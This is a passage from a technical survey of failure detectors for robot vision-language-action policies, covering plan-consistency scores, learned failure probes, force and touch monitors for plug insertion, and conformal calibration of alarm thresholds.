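### Comparing one plan with the next

In 2024, Agia and colleagues introduced Sentinel, a detector that checks whether successive action chunks agree. Suppose the policy plans a chunk of 16 actions and the robot carries out eight before the policy plans the next chunk. The last eight actions of the old chunk and the first eight of the new one then cover the same moments. Sentinel samples many chunks each time the policy plans, measures how far successive sets of samples differ over the overlap, and adds up the differences during the run to get a score called STAC. A vision-language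 model separately checks whether the task is progressing.

Comparing whole sets of samples works even when the policy has several good options. If half the samples in each plan slide the plug left and half slide it right, the sets match. But if the policy then settles on the left, all the new samples go left and the score rises even though nothing is wrong. Römer and colleagues found that STAC tends to score such moments as uncertain. The method also needs consecutive plans to overlap. In Lee and Har's tests of π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, the robot finished every chunk before the policy planned again, so there would have been nothing to compare.

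When Xu and colleagues reproduced STAC with 256 samples per step, it took 1.45 seconds per step, against 0.04 seconds for logpZO. In nearly all their simulated settings, STAC's alarms came after the average successful run would have finished. Römer and colleagues explain the delay by noting that a running total separates failures from successes largely because failed runs last longer. If a score adds 0.1 at every step and the threshold is 15, a successful run that ends after 140 steps stays below the threshold, while a run that continues to the 300-step limit reaches it at step 150, whatever the robot is doing.

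### Learning from failures as well

*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trained its detector on both successful and failed runs. The detector takes as input the VLA's hidden features, which are the numbers in the network's final layer just before they become action tokens or a flow direction. In plots of these features for π0-FAST, a token-based relative of π0, failed runs from different tasks gathered in the same region. In one example, the features moved into that region after the robot dropped a pot. If failures share such a region, a detector might recognise them in tasks it has never seen.

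One version of SAFE passes the features *e* at each step through a small network *g*, squeezes the result to a value between 0 and 1, and keeps a running sum:

*s*ₜ = σ(*g*(*e*₁)) + σ(*g*(*e*₂)) + … + σ(*g*(*e*ₜ))

In training, the penalty at step *t* is *t* − *s*ₜ if the run failed and *s*ₜ if it succeeded, where *s*ₜ is the running sum. If the sum is 3 after ten steps, the penalty is 7 in a failed run and 3 in a successful one. The other version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, and outputs a single value between 0 and 1. Both versions need only one label per run, so every step of a failed run counts as failure, even a good approach at the start.

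To test transfer, Gu and colleagues set aside three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks and, in a second simulator called SimplerEnv, one of four tasks for each robot. These are the AUROC values on the tasks they held back:

| Detector | OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | π0, LIBERO-10 | π0, SimplerEnv | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, running sum | 0.735 | 0.804 | 0.733 | 0.848 | 0.780 |
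| SAFE, LSTM | 0.725 | 0.845 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.770 |
| Nearest stored features | 0.695 | 0.846 | 0.703 | 0.713 | 0.739 |
| logpZO, adapted | 0.529 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.747 | 0.710 |
| STAC, ten samples | – | 0.853 | 0.479 | 0.622 | 0.651 |

SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step. Sampling ten chunks instead of one made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower.

The method in the third row stores features from successes and failures and checks which group the current features are closer to, without training a network. It comes within about four points of SAFE, so much of the useful information is already in the VLA's features. The fourth row isn't a fair test of learning from successes alone, because Gu and colleagues gave logpZO a second model fitted to failures and subtracted one score from the other.

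A detector trained on failures may learn only which tasks are hard. If the policy nearly always fails at one task and succeeds at another, recognising the task is enough for a high AUROC. The simulated tests don't control for this, but the real-robot test does. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks with π0-FAST, so knowing the task gave no clue to the outcome. The running-sum version of SAFE did best in that test too.

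Failed runs last longer, which could also raise the running sum's AUROC, as it does for STAC, because the AUROC uses each run's highest score. But in two successful real runs that Gu and colleagues show, the score stopped rising once the task was complete.

### Deliberate changes to the scene

In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE under larger changes, such as clutter, different lighting and new objects. They then tried to prepare the detector for such changes with contrast sets, which are altered versions of familiar scenes. For example, they put a marker or a soft toy beside the cube, or reworded the instruction "pick up the cube" as "grab the cube". They ran the policy again under each change and added the new successes and failures to the data used to train the detector and set its threshold.

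They report F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. The values are averages over nine alarm settings, from strict to sensitive:

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm in every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFE with contrast sets | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

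Contrast sets improved the results in every column. But on the real robot with π0, both detectors scored worse than a rule that raises an alarm in every run. That rule gets a high F1 when most runs fail, and the detectors' average includes strict settings at which they seldom raise an alarm, so one well-chosen setting might score better. Still, the SAFE result for π0 shows that a detector can perform very badly under changes that its training data didn't cover.

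Some of the improvement may come from the extra data, since the contrast sets enlarged the pool of training runs for π0 on the real robot from 44 to 76. Rajaprakash and colleagues also report ROC-AUC, but in their version a detector that raises an alarm in every run scores 0 instead of the usual 0.5, so their values can't be compared with the AUROC values for SAFE.

Rajaprakash and colleagues changed what the robot sees and reads but did not change how the contact behaves. For a plug, physical changes would be more useful, such as a tighter socket, a small offset or a worn pin.

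### Warning before the failure

SAFE labels every step of a failed run as failure, so much of its training data can come from after the mistake. It may learn what a dropped cup looks like instead of what precedes a drop. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore cuts each failed run at the moment the mistake becomes apparent and trains only on the steps up to that point. Its detector, VLA-TuG, takes features from one layer in the vision-language part of π0.5 or GR00T N1.7, averages them separately for each of two cameras and the instruction, and passes the averages through an LSTM.

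Their test counts an alarm as a catch only if it comes no later than the failure. They plot the share of failures caught in this way against the false alarm rate, up to a rate of 40%, and report the area under the curve as a percentage of the maximum. An alarm that fires at random on the first step would score 20. All learned detectors in the comparison read the same features except those based on actions:

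| Test setting | VLA-TuG, familiar tasks | VLA-TuG, new tasks | SAFE (LSTM), familiar tasks | SAFE (LSTM), new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 75.1 | 47.9 | 75.5 | 34.9 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-10 | 70.5 | 47.4 | 74.1 | 51.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-X, new tasks | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-X, new combinations | 67.0 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 41.2 |
| GR00T N1.7, LIBERO-X, new skills | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
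| GR00T N1.7, real arm | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

Half of the LIBERO-10 runs had a partly blocked camera view. LIBERO-X is a harder variant of LIBERO. On LIBERO-X, training on the steps before the failure gave earlier detection than the other labelling methods Podolinsky and colleagues tried. The largest gain over SAFE's LSTM there came with entirely new skills, such as pushing a button when no training task involved one.

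Both detectors do much worse on new tasks. On the real arm they score only about five points above random alarms, and even that margin is uncertain because each threshold was set using just 12 to 14 successful runs. The detectors may have partly learned which familiar tasks are hard, which would explain the drop. VLA-TuG's labels make this possible because they mark every step before the mistake as failure, and the test counts an alarm on the first step as early. Unfamiliar images alone could also explain the drop.

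STAC, which is not trained on failures, scored 36.4 on the new LIBERO-10 tasks with π0.5, slightly above the LSTM version of SAFE. It scored below that version in the other four settings with results for both. Recorded failures therefore seem to help most when the new tasks resemble the recorded ones.

VLA-TuG calibrates its threshold to satisfy limits on both false alarms and failures without an early warning. If the recorded runs can't support both limits, it returns no threshold. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test configurations for most targets, and the published success rates for the guarantee exclude those cases.

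### Naming the type of failure

When VLA-TuG raises an alarm, a second output classifies the failure as one of ten types, including a failed grasp, a displaced object, a failed placement or insertion, a button press without effect, and a stuck robot. This could help choose the response, since a missed grasp may need only another try, but the robot should stop pushing if a plug is stuck.

The accuracy in naming the type is still modest. Podolinsky and colleagues average accuracy over the types, so that common types don't dominate, and report the relative improvement over always naming the most common type. On new simulated tasks, the improvement was up to 79%. Always giving the same answer would score 10% with ten types, so a 79% improvement means an accuracy of about 18%. On new real tasks, the improvement was 8%. The correct type was more often among the top three guesses, which may be enough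 to choose the most cautious of the three corresponding responses.

The failure types don't reliably separate safe contact from unsafe contact. "Placement or insertion failure" covers both a plug that stopped short without damage and one that bent its pins on the rim. "Object displacement" is closer to a safety limit, but it applies only to failed runs, so a run in which the robot knocks over a glass and still completes its task doesn't get that label.

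### Which runs to record for contact

FAIL-Detect, FIPER, RAFAIL, SAFE, SAFECAST and VLA-TuG are trained or tested against task failure, and none of their labels include harm from force. For VLA-TuG, Google's Gemini model labeled the time and type of each failure from video. In one run on a real robot, the gripper missed a mushroom and hit the table, and the researchers treat this as a failed grasp regardless of how hard it hit.

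In SafeVLA-Bench, about 22% of π0.5's successful LIBERO runs broke a safety limit. A detector fitted to all successful runs would learn to treat the unsafe contacts in those runs as normal, and a detector trained on outcomes would learn to give them a low score. To correct this, a team can remove runs that broke a limit from the first detector's training data. For the second detector, it can include successful runs and replace each run's outcome with a label at each step, such as whether the force will exceed its limit within the next half second.

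Such labels require examples of harmful contact, which are expensive. Gu and colleagues recorded 390 real failures. Podolinsky and colleagues recorded 254, but 57% of those were failed grasps, which usually cost nothing. Xu and colleagues mention an earlier robot that collected about 2,000 attempts in roughly two hours by resetting the scene itself, but resetting the scene does not repair a bent pin. Cheap spare connectors and a softer arm would reduce the cost of damage, although a softer arm also changes the forces the detector is supposed to learn.

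A detector can also be trained on simulated failures. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained one entirely in simulation, set its threshold with real runs, and got better results than with their small set of real runs alone. Their failures were visible, though, and simulated force peaks are less trustworthy, since some of those in SafeVLA-Bench may have come from how the simulator resolves contact.

A team that starts with few failures can first train a detector on successful runs and save every failure and near miss for later training. If an unnecessary stop does little harm but a jam can break the part, raising an alarm when either detector triggers makes more sense than waiting for both. That rule can cause too many false alarms to be usable. In FIPER, it left only 5% of successful runs without an alarm, so the team has to measure the false alarms on its own robot.

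As with VFD, the update rate limits what such a detector can catch. VLA-TuG adds only 0.12 milliseconds of computing per step, but on LIBERO-X it gets new features once every 400 milliseconds, when the policy plans its next chunk. In SafeVLA-Bench, the force in a typical LIBERO violation stayed above its limit for 50 milliseconds. A detector tied to the policy's planning cycle can warn of such a peak only if the features change at least one cycle earlier.

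## Adding force and touch to the monitor

Suppose one plug is fully seated and another has jammed a fraction of a millimetre short of its seat. If the images and the arm's pose are the same in both cases, a monitor that uses only those inputs can't separate them. Its score is a function of the image and the pose:

score = *f*(image, pose)

If a jam and a good insertion give the monitor the same inputs, *f* gives them the same score, and adding random sampling to the score doesn't help tell them apart. Over many such pairs the AUROC is 0.5, and a threshold that catches 80% of the jams also raises an alarm in 80% of the good insertions. A larger network or more demonstrations wouldn't solve this, because they would change *f* but not its inputs.

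The argument applies only to the inputs the monitor receives. Earlier images may have differed, for instance if the jammed plug went in at a slight tilt, so a monitor with memory could still find evidence of the jam. The commanded target also helps, because the spring-like controller pushes harder the further the target lies beyond a blocked plug. A team without a force sensor can therefore give its monitor both the target and the pose, although joint friction makes them only a rough guide to the force.

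*Facet-0* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to install computer parts with clearances of 0.1 to 0.3 mm. One step is to press a memory module down until it locks. The paper describes a jam as a wrench (combined force and torque) that rises while displacement stalls, and a skewed part as a sideways moment that persists while the arm pushes straight ahead. No single reading shows either pattern, so the policy receives the last ten wrench readings, which cover about two thirds of a second at the training data's 15 frames a second.

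Facet-0 also has a critic, a network that estimates how well a proposed action chunk will turn out. It learns from a reward for completed steps, minus a penalty for excess force:

penalty = α · max(0, wrench relative to the limit for this phase − 1)

A wrench at 1.5 times the limit incurs a penalty of 0.5α. In a published example with a graphics card, the output of a critic that used only vision and robot state hardly changed in response to the contact. A critic that also used the predicted wrench distinguished a clean insertion from a failure that looked much the same. Deng and colleagues use the critic to improve the policy, not to raise alarms, so the example gives no error rate.

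Without the critic's force input, the peak sideways force in memory insertions rose from 0.2 to 0.5 times that of a version that made no such use of force at all. Success fell from 95% to 85%, a difference of only two runs in 20. Unlike LIBERO, this study counts an installation as a success only if it also stayed within the force limit.

### Why a force threshold also fails

The simplest use of a force sensor, an alarm at a fixed force, works poorly when the safe force changes during a task. In Facet-0's training data, the peak forces form two groups, a low one during alignment and one roughly ten times higher during seating. For a processor, the limit is 8 N while the fragile pins settle and 35 N while the socket closes. An alarm at 35 N would let the arm press on the pins with more than four times the permitted force, and an alarm at 8 N could interrupt a normal closure.

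*FR-VLA* (2026) compares two ways to set how much attention a policy gives to force. The first bases attention on the magnitude of the measured force and torque. The second uses part of the network to predict, from the images and the instruction, whether the robot is moving freely, approaching or in contact, and bases attention on that prediction. On a gear assembly task, the first method succeeded in 14 of 20 runs and the second in 18 of 20.

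A difference of four runs could be chance (p ≈ 0.24 by Fisher's exact test), and the comparison was between policies, not alarms. Still, a recorded cable insertion shows how the size of a force can mislead. The plug jammed twice, and each time the arm pulled back and the force fell almost to zero. The phase-based policy kept attending to force during both retreats. Attention tied to the size of the force would have faded just as the drop in force showed that the correction was working.

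A monitor could use an inferred phase to choose its force limit, but the inference is sometimes wrong. Balanced accuracy ranged from 81% for cleaning a curved surface to 94% for the gear, and most errors fell near the start and end of contact. Such a monitor would be least reliable at first touch, when switching limits matters most. The phase is also inferred from images, so it can't distinguish a seated plug from a jammed one that looks the same.

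*FR-VLA* sorts short stretches of wrench data into eight recurring patterns per task. In screw tightening, one pattern was 3.3 times as likely as average to coincide with jamming. The researchers defined jamming as pushing under high load without progress and then retreating, and holding as staying nearly still under high load, as in seating. A live monitor has to distinguish the two before any retreat happens, so it needs another signal.

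### One insertion, four readings

The numbers in this example are invented, but the sequence follows the plug insertion described earlier. The controller's stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and its target advances by 30 mm a second, so the force on a blocked plug rises by 30 N a second. Depth is measured from the face of the socket, and the plug is seated at 14 mm.

The monitor compares each reading with the one 0.2 seconds earlier. It suspects a blockage when the force has risen by at least 5 N and the depth has changed by less than 0.5 mm:

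| Time | Force | Change in force | Depth | Change in depth | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0 N | 0 N | −15 mm | +6 mm | Free motion: continue |
| 1.1 s | 3 N | +3 N | 0 mm | +3 mm | First touch: continue |
| 2.8 s | 6 N | +6 N | 3 mm | 0 mm | Blocked early: alarm if this lasts 0.1 s |
| 6.0 s | 21 N | +6 N | 14 mm | 0 mm | Seated: stop pushing |

The plug enters the holes between the second and third readings, and the force drops back to zero. After the alarm, the arm backs off and tries again, so the last reading comes from the second attempt.

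The jam and the correct seating show the same changes in force and depth, but in different places. A plain 20 N threshold would have interrupted the good insertion at 6.0 seconds. It would also have caught the jam, but nearly 0.4 seconds later than the rule based on force and depth, which raises its alarm at about 9 N.

This rule needs an accurate depth measurement. If the plug slips 2 mm in the gripper, the wrist travels 2 mm further than the plug, and a plug stuck at 12 mm appears to be seated. A position measurement accurate only to 0.5 mm also cannot detect a part that jams 0.3 mm short of its seat. In these cases, the monitor needs other evidence, such as a persistent sideways moment or the brief change in force when a latch snaps shut.

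The rule also fails when the robot pushes slowly. If the target advances at 10 mm a second, the force on a blocked plug rises by only 2 N in each 0.2-second window and never meets the 5 N condition. A developer can add a longer window, but each new speed, part or stiffness may need another adjustment.

### A detector trained on force and motion

*CoTacWAM* (Jin, Ma et al., 2026) replaces such hand-written rules with a small trained network. This detector takes the forces and torques from a touch sensor on each of the robot's two fingertips, along with the recent motion of the joints and gripper. It doesn't use camera images. It runs on the robot's controller independently of the policy, so its alarms don't have to wait for the next action chunk.

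The network is a one-layer gated recurrent unit (GRU) that updates a memory of 128 numbers with each reading. A small output stage turns that memory into a failure score. Because the memory depends on earlier readings, the same resistance can produce a low score after steady progress and a high score after a stall.

The monitor raises an alarm only if the score stays above a threshold for a set interval and the readings are valid and recent throughout. Each task has its own calibrated threshold. With a threshold of 0.7 and an interval of five readings, five scores of 0.8 in a row would trigger an alarm, but the scores 0.3, 0.9, 0.4 would not. The interval prevents a brief knock or a normal pause from stopping the robot.

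Jin and colleagues trained the detector on recordings with annotated contact and motion events, leaving out ambiguous intervals. They used separate recordings for training, setting the threshold and evaluation. On recorded insertions, the detector caught 95.0% of failures. A second output detects when the robot has withdrawn the plug without dropping it, and matched the labels in 94.7% of the attempts that had a usable end point. Both outputs were correct in 86.3% of all failed attempts.

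The labels for this test came from rules rather than from someone who inspected the plug, so the 95.0% figure measures agreement with those rules. Jin and colleagues don't report a false alarm rate, which makes the figure hard to judge. They also don't report the alarm delay or the length of the confirmation interval. In the example above, every extra 0.1 seconds of confirmation adds 3 N to the force on a blocked plug, so a half-second interval would add 15 N.

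On the real robot, allowing automatic retries raised insertion success from 50% to 80%, with 20 trials in each condition. The retries depend on both the alarms and the learned corrections, so the result suggests the alarms were useful but doesn't show how many were unnecessary.

Fingertip sensors also respond to the grip itself. Jin and colleagues tested whether their networks could recognise contact between the fingertips and the held object. Using only the wrist camera, the network was right in 92.65% of samples, compared with 81.37% for always guessing the same answer. A camera can often show that the gripper still holds the plug, but this test didn't cover what the plug was touching.

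### Comparing the force with a forecast

A monitor can also judge a force reading against a prediction for that moment. A model forecasts the wrench that the planned movements should produce, and the monitor subtracts the forecast from the measurement:

gap = measured wrench − predicted wrench

In the insertion example, a good forecast would be about 0 N at a depth of 3 mm and 21 N on reaching 14 mm, without anyone entering the seated depth by hand. The jam then has a gap of 6 N and the correct seating has a gap of 0 N, even though seating involves more than three times the force.

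*FAWAM* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to correct the robot's movements. Its world action model runs once a second and predicts the wrench along with the actions. A small network runs ten times a second and receives the gap, the last half second of wrench readings, the upcoming actions with their predicted forces, and the robot's state. It outputs a correction to the actions and a gate value between 0 and 1. The robot applies the correction only if the gate value exceeds 0.8.

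To train this network, operators took over in 20 episodes per task when they noticed abnormal contact. The gate learned to output 1 for those moments and 0 for normal execution, so it works much like an alarm but triggers a correction instead of a stop.

He and colleagues then disturbed the robot during four tasks, with five trials per task and condition. These are the numbers of successful trials:

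| Disturbance | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tilting a whiteboard during erasing | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Changing a cucumber's height during peeling | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Moving a heavy box during pivoting | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Raising or lowering a vase's end during wiping | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The paper's results list the third task as cucumber slicing, but its text describes box pivoting, the task used in its other experiments. Total successes rose from 3 to 16 out of 20 trials, too large a difference to attribute to chance.

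The trials test correction, so they don't show how well the gate would work as an alarm. If extra corrections did no harm, the results would not reveal a gate that opened too often, and a failed trial could mean either that the gate stayed closed or that the correction was wrong. In undisturbed runs, applying the correction all the time lowered success from 19 to 16 of 20 in peeling and from 17 to 16 in wiping. Removing the wrench inputs lowered it to 15 in both. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the gap, because the network also receives the wrench readings.

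Anyone who wants to turn the gap into an alarm faces some further problems, which follow from how the forecast works:

- The forecast depends on recent wrench readings. If a jam has already begun when the model makes its next forecast, the model may predict the high force and the gap may close. An alarm should therefore stay on until something confirms that the plug is free.
- A correct forecast with the wrong timing also produces a gap. If the plug reaches the bottom 0.1 seconds later than predicted, the gap at a rise of 30 N a second is 3 N, so the threshold has to allow for at least that much.
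- A model trained on rough demonstrations will predict rough contact, and the gap will be small while the arm presses too hard. The monitor still needs a separate limit on the force itself.

Corrections cause another difficulty, because once the robot departs from the planned actions, the forecast for those actions no longer applies.

### Monitoring the order of contacts

A monitor may not need to forecast the whole force curve if a task has a clear sequence of contacts. In *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation*, Li and Brock (2026) represent a task as a chain of movements, each guided by a physical constraint such as a surface, a hinge or a sliding joint. The robot switches to the next movement when it makes or breaks contact, or when the gripper opens or closes.

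One demonstration doesn't contain enough contact information to identify every constraint, because people who know a task well barely touch anything they don't need to. The robot therefore replays the demonstration with small exploratory movements to learn which contact changes to expect. If a different change occurs during execution, the monitor treats the current movement as a failure, and a person can guide the arm back to a familiar contact state.

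The plug should touch the socket face, lose contact force as the pins enter, meet friction, and then reach a hard stop. The jam at 3 mm is a hard stop that comes before the friction of a proper insertion. An alarm based on this order can show which event went wrong. It also doesn't require an exact depth or force curve, so it should tolerate a socket slightly deeper or tighter than the one in the demonstration.

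Li and Brock report more than 90% success on seven real tasks, but this figure measures the whole method, including its compliant control and human corrections. Their policy has an explicit list of expected contacts. A VLA has no such list, so a team would have to build one for each task and allow for normal repetition, since a plug may touch and leave the socket's face several times during a search. Checking the order of contacts also doesn't limit their force, so an arm that presses on the right surface at the right time with three times the usual force would pass.

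### Drift, sampling and missing readings

A force sensor's zero point can shift with temperature and wear, and a cable or tool adds its own load. If the reading has drifted by 3 N, a 5 N threshold triggers at 2 N or 8 N of real force, depending on the direction of the drift. *FR-VLA* corrects for this in its contact labels by using the median of the last ten contact-free readings as a reference. Contact begins when the force differs from the reference by at least 5 N for three readings, and ends when the difference stays below 2.5 N for five readings.

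The procedure normally freezes its reference during contact but makes an exception for steady loads such as the pull of a cable. If the standard deviation of the force is below 1.5 N over 1.5 seconds, the procedure includes the steady load in its new reference. This is reasonable for labelling recordings but would be dangerous in a live monitor, because a plug pressed against the rim with a constant 20 N would count as free of contact after 1.5 seconds. A live monitor should reset its reference only when the arm is known to be touching nothing.

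That labelling procedure uses ten readings a second, so three readings in a row take about 0.3 seconds. It can miss force peaks as short as those in SafeVLA-Bench, and later processing cannot recover a peak that fell between two readings. A contact-force monitor should therefore read the sensor at its full rate even if the policy runs more slowly. Facet-0 keeps the faster wrench data for a compliant controller that runs 200 times a second.

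Filtering can also remove peaks. He and colleagues record the wrench 120 times a second and smooth it with a second-order filter that suppresses changes faster than about ten cycles a second. By the filter's standard formula, this delays slow changes by about 20 milliseconds and reduces a 100 N knock lasting 10 milliseconds to less than 30 N. The smoothed signal suits a learned score, but a hard force limit should use the raw signal, filtered only enough to reject electrical noise.

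Missing readings need their own marker, because if the software replaces a lost signal with zeros, a disconnected sensor looks like free motion. CoTacWAM records which sensors are valid, so it can distinguish a missing fingertip reading from a valid reading of no contact. Its labels count one valid fingertip reading of contact as enough to establish contact, but both fingertip readings must be valid to rule it out. With the wrist camera and one fingertip sensor missing, the contact estimate was right in 95.6% of samples when the left fingertip sensor remained and 87.7% when the right one did, so losing one sensor can matter more than losing the other.

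CoTacWAM's detector raises an alarm only while its readings are valid and recent. This avoids false alarms from faulty data, but if a sensor cable comes loose during a jam, the detector can't confirm the failure and the arm keeps pushing. Losing force data during contact should therefore trigger its own response before the force can pass its limit. If the force on a blocked plug is 9 N and rises by 30 N a second, the robot has a little under 0.4 seconds to react before it reaches a 20 N limit.

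## Setting the alarm threshold

A force limit of 20 N can come from a connector's rating, but most uncertainty scores have no physical unit, so developers set their thresholds from recorded runs. They can use conformal prediction to calculate how high the threshold must be to keep one kind of error below a chosen rate, and how many runs they need to claim that rate.

### Fifty successful runs

Suppose a team has recorded 50 successful insertions and wants no more than 10% of future successful ones to trigger an alarm. It takes the highest score from each run, because a single crossing is enough to sound the alarm, and sorts the 50 peaks from low to high. The threshold is the peak at this rank:

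rank = (50 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 45.9, rounded up to 46

This is called split conformal prediction because the team keeps the calibration runs separate from the runs that trained the detector. If a new successful run resembles the other 50, it is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 51. It triggers an alarm only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8%, regardless of how the scores are distributed.

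| False-alarm target | Threshold with 50 runs | Average false-alarm rate | Fewest runs that allow the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46th smallest peak | 9.8% | 9 |
| 5% | 49th smallest peak | 3.9% | 19 |
| 2% | Highest peak | 2.0% | 49 |
| 1% | None | – | 99 |

For a 1% target, the threshold would have to be the 51st-lowest peak, but there are only 50. The team can still use the highest peak, but then it can claim only 2%.

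Lee and Har used this procedure with a 5% false-alarm target and 50 successful runs for each simulated task suite, five from each of its ten tasks. The bound applies to the mixture of tasks, not to each task. If the tasks are equally common, the average could be 5% even if half of the successful runs of one task raised false alarms and the other nine tasks had none.

The rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. The true rate for any one set follows a beta distribution if the scores are independent and continuous (*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025). If many teams each set their threshold at the 46th of 50 peaks, nine out of ten would have a true rate between about 4% and 17%, and 43% would exceed their 10% target. A team that wants to be 95% sure of staying below 10% would need to use the 49th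 peak.

Calibration runs for a contact alarm should be those that stayed within every force limit, whether or not the task succeeded. Otherwise, the peaks from rough but successful insertions will raise the threshold.

None of this bounds the number of missed failures. With the threshold at the 46th peak, a monitor that outputs random numbers would still have a false-alarm rate of 9.8%, but it would catch only about 10% of failures.

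### Bounding missed failures instead

A team has to calibrate on failures to bound missed failures. Feldman and colleagues did this with drones by having a person watch recorded or simulated flights and stop each one when it became unsafe. They stored the state at that moment, and their monitor raises an alarm when the current state comes close enough to a stored one. They use the same ranking argument to set the distance so that the alarm region contains, on average, at least a chosen share of future unsafe states. The method also calibrates on the same stored states instead of holding some back, which matters when there are only about 25.

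With an ordinary score, the rank counts up from the lowest peak instead of down from the highest. For 20 unsafe runs and a 10% limit on misses, the rank is 21 × 0.10 = 2.1, rounded down to 2. The alarm sounds at or above the second-lowest peak, and a new unsafe run has a 2/21 (9.5%) chance of staying below it. This threshold does not limit false alarms. If the score were random, the alarm would also stop about 90% of the good runs.

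The score in an unsafe run may peak after the damage, so the team should cut each run at the last moment when stopping would still have helped. Feldman and colleagues allow for this by letting a person stop a flight early or marking a state several steps before the failure.

A team with both good and unsafe runs can check whether one threshold satisfies both limits. If the good runs require a threshold of at least 5 and the unsafe runs require one of at most 7, any threshold from 5 to 7 works. If the good runs require at least 7 and the unsafe runs at most 5, no threshold works, because the score doesn't separate the runs well enough for the chosen limits. VLA-TuG then returns no threshold, and the team needs a better score or looser limits.

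### Thresholds that change during a run

Many scores rise during ordinary contact. Suppose successful runs average a score of 2 during the approach, with a spread of 1, and 6 during contact, with a spread of 2. A constant threshold has to be around 9 to allow for normal contact, so a score of 6 during the approach doesn't trigger an alarm, even though it is four spreads above the average for that phase.

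Functional conformal prediction replaces the constant with a curve. Xu and colleagues use it in FAIL-Detect and divide the successful calibration runs into two groups. The first group gives the average score at each moment and, in one version, the spread. Each run in the second group then contributes one number, its largest deviation:

deviation of a run = max over *t* of (score at *t* − average at *t*)/(spread at *t*)

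The team ranks these deviations as before to find a multiplier *h*, and the threshold is

threshold at *t* = average at *t* + *h* · spread at *t*

If *h* is 1.5, the threshold in the example is 3.5 during the approach and 9 during contact. Because each run contributes only its largest deviation, the false-alarm limit covers the whole run, however many times the monitor checks the score. (The formula in the FAIL-Detect appendix subtracts the score from the average. That would measure dips, so anyone who implements an upper threshold has to reverse it.)

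Xu and colleagues tested the curve on STAC, the detector that compares successive action plans and adds up the differences. In a task where the robot places a square nut on a peg, the average detection time fell from 352 steps with a constant threshold to 119 with the curve. Successful runs took 151 steps on average. Detection was faster with the curve in all eight simulated settings, but accuracy, weighted by how common success and failure were, improved in five and fell in three, in one case from 0.26 to 0.05.

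Tests on real robots rarely produce enough runs for such a curve. Xu and colleagues set a 5% target for all eight hardware bands, but a 5% target requires 19 runs to set the multiplier, and five of the bands used only 12 to 18. With 12 runs, even a threshold set at the largest deviation supports a limit of only 1/13, or 7.7%. The researchers also observed that changing the target between 1% and 10% had little effect on the real robot, because with so few runs several targets give the same threshold.

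A curve indexed by time also assumes that successful runs keep roughly the same pace. At eight seconds, the robot may have seated the plug in one run and still be searching for the holes in another. Lee and Har chose a constant threshold because unfamiliar conditions can change the robot's speed.

For contact tasks, the team could instead index the curve by contact regime. It would compute an average and a spread for each of approach, search and seating, then set a single limit based on each run's largest deviation across all three. Giving each regime its own 5% limit could cause false alarms in up to 15% of runs. The monitor would also have to identify the regime correctly, which it does least reliably at first touch.

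*SAFE* calibrates its curve on successful runs from tasks the detector has seen, then applies it to new tasks. *SAFE* states that a score outside the band indicates failure with a nominal confidence of 1 − α, where α is the false-alarm target. A 5% target means that 5% of successful runs trigger an alarm, but the share of alarms that are real failures can be far below 95%.

### Calibrating actions and robot states

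*ReconVLA* (Chen, Lyu and Beksi, 2026) proposed applying conformal prediction both to the policy's action outputs, so that the robot can choose the least uncertain of several actions, and to the robot's states, to detect unsafe ones before a failure. The revised and renamed version, *SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and Beksi, 2026), keeps both parts but claims a conformal guarantee only for the actions.

The policy samples several action chunks from the same image, and a small network estimates how far each chunk will be from what the demonstrator did. Training penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, so the network learns to predict a high quantile of this distance rather than the average. If the chosen quantile is 90%, the penalty for an estimate that is 1 mm too low is nine times the penalty for one that is 1 mm too high.

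The researchers then compare the estimates with the true distances on held-out data and add a correction *q*:

upper bound = estimated distance + *q*

If the true distance exceeds the estimate by 0.5 mm at the required rank, *q* is 0.5 mm. Chunks with estimates of 2 and 3 mm then get bounds of 2.5 and 3.5 mm, and the robot executes the one with the lower bound. It would have picked the same chunk without the correction, because *q* is the same for both. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal step puts the estimates on a calibrated scale but doesn't change their ranking.

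The guarantee also covers only one randomly sampled chunk, whereas the robot executes the chunk with the lowest estimated distance. This favours chunks whose distance the network has underestimated, so the bound may fail more often for executed chunks than for sampled ones. Distance from the demonstrator also does not measure harm. Sliding the plug right can be safe even if the demonstrator slid it left, and copying the demonstrator's downward push can bend the pins if the plug has jammed.

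For the states, SentryVLA uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far the policy's internal features are from their average in successful runs. This distance divides each deviation by the usual spread in that direction, so a deviation of 3 counts as 3 where the spread is 1 and as 0.5 where it is 6. Lyu and colleagues set the threshold at a high quantile of the scores from successful runs or, when they have labelled failures, at the value that best separates failures from successes. They describe this part as a distance-based anomaly detector and make no claim about its error rate on new runs.

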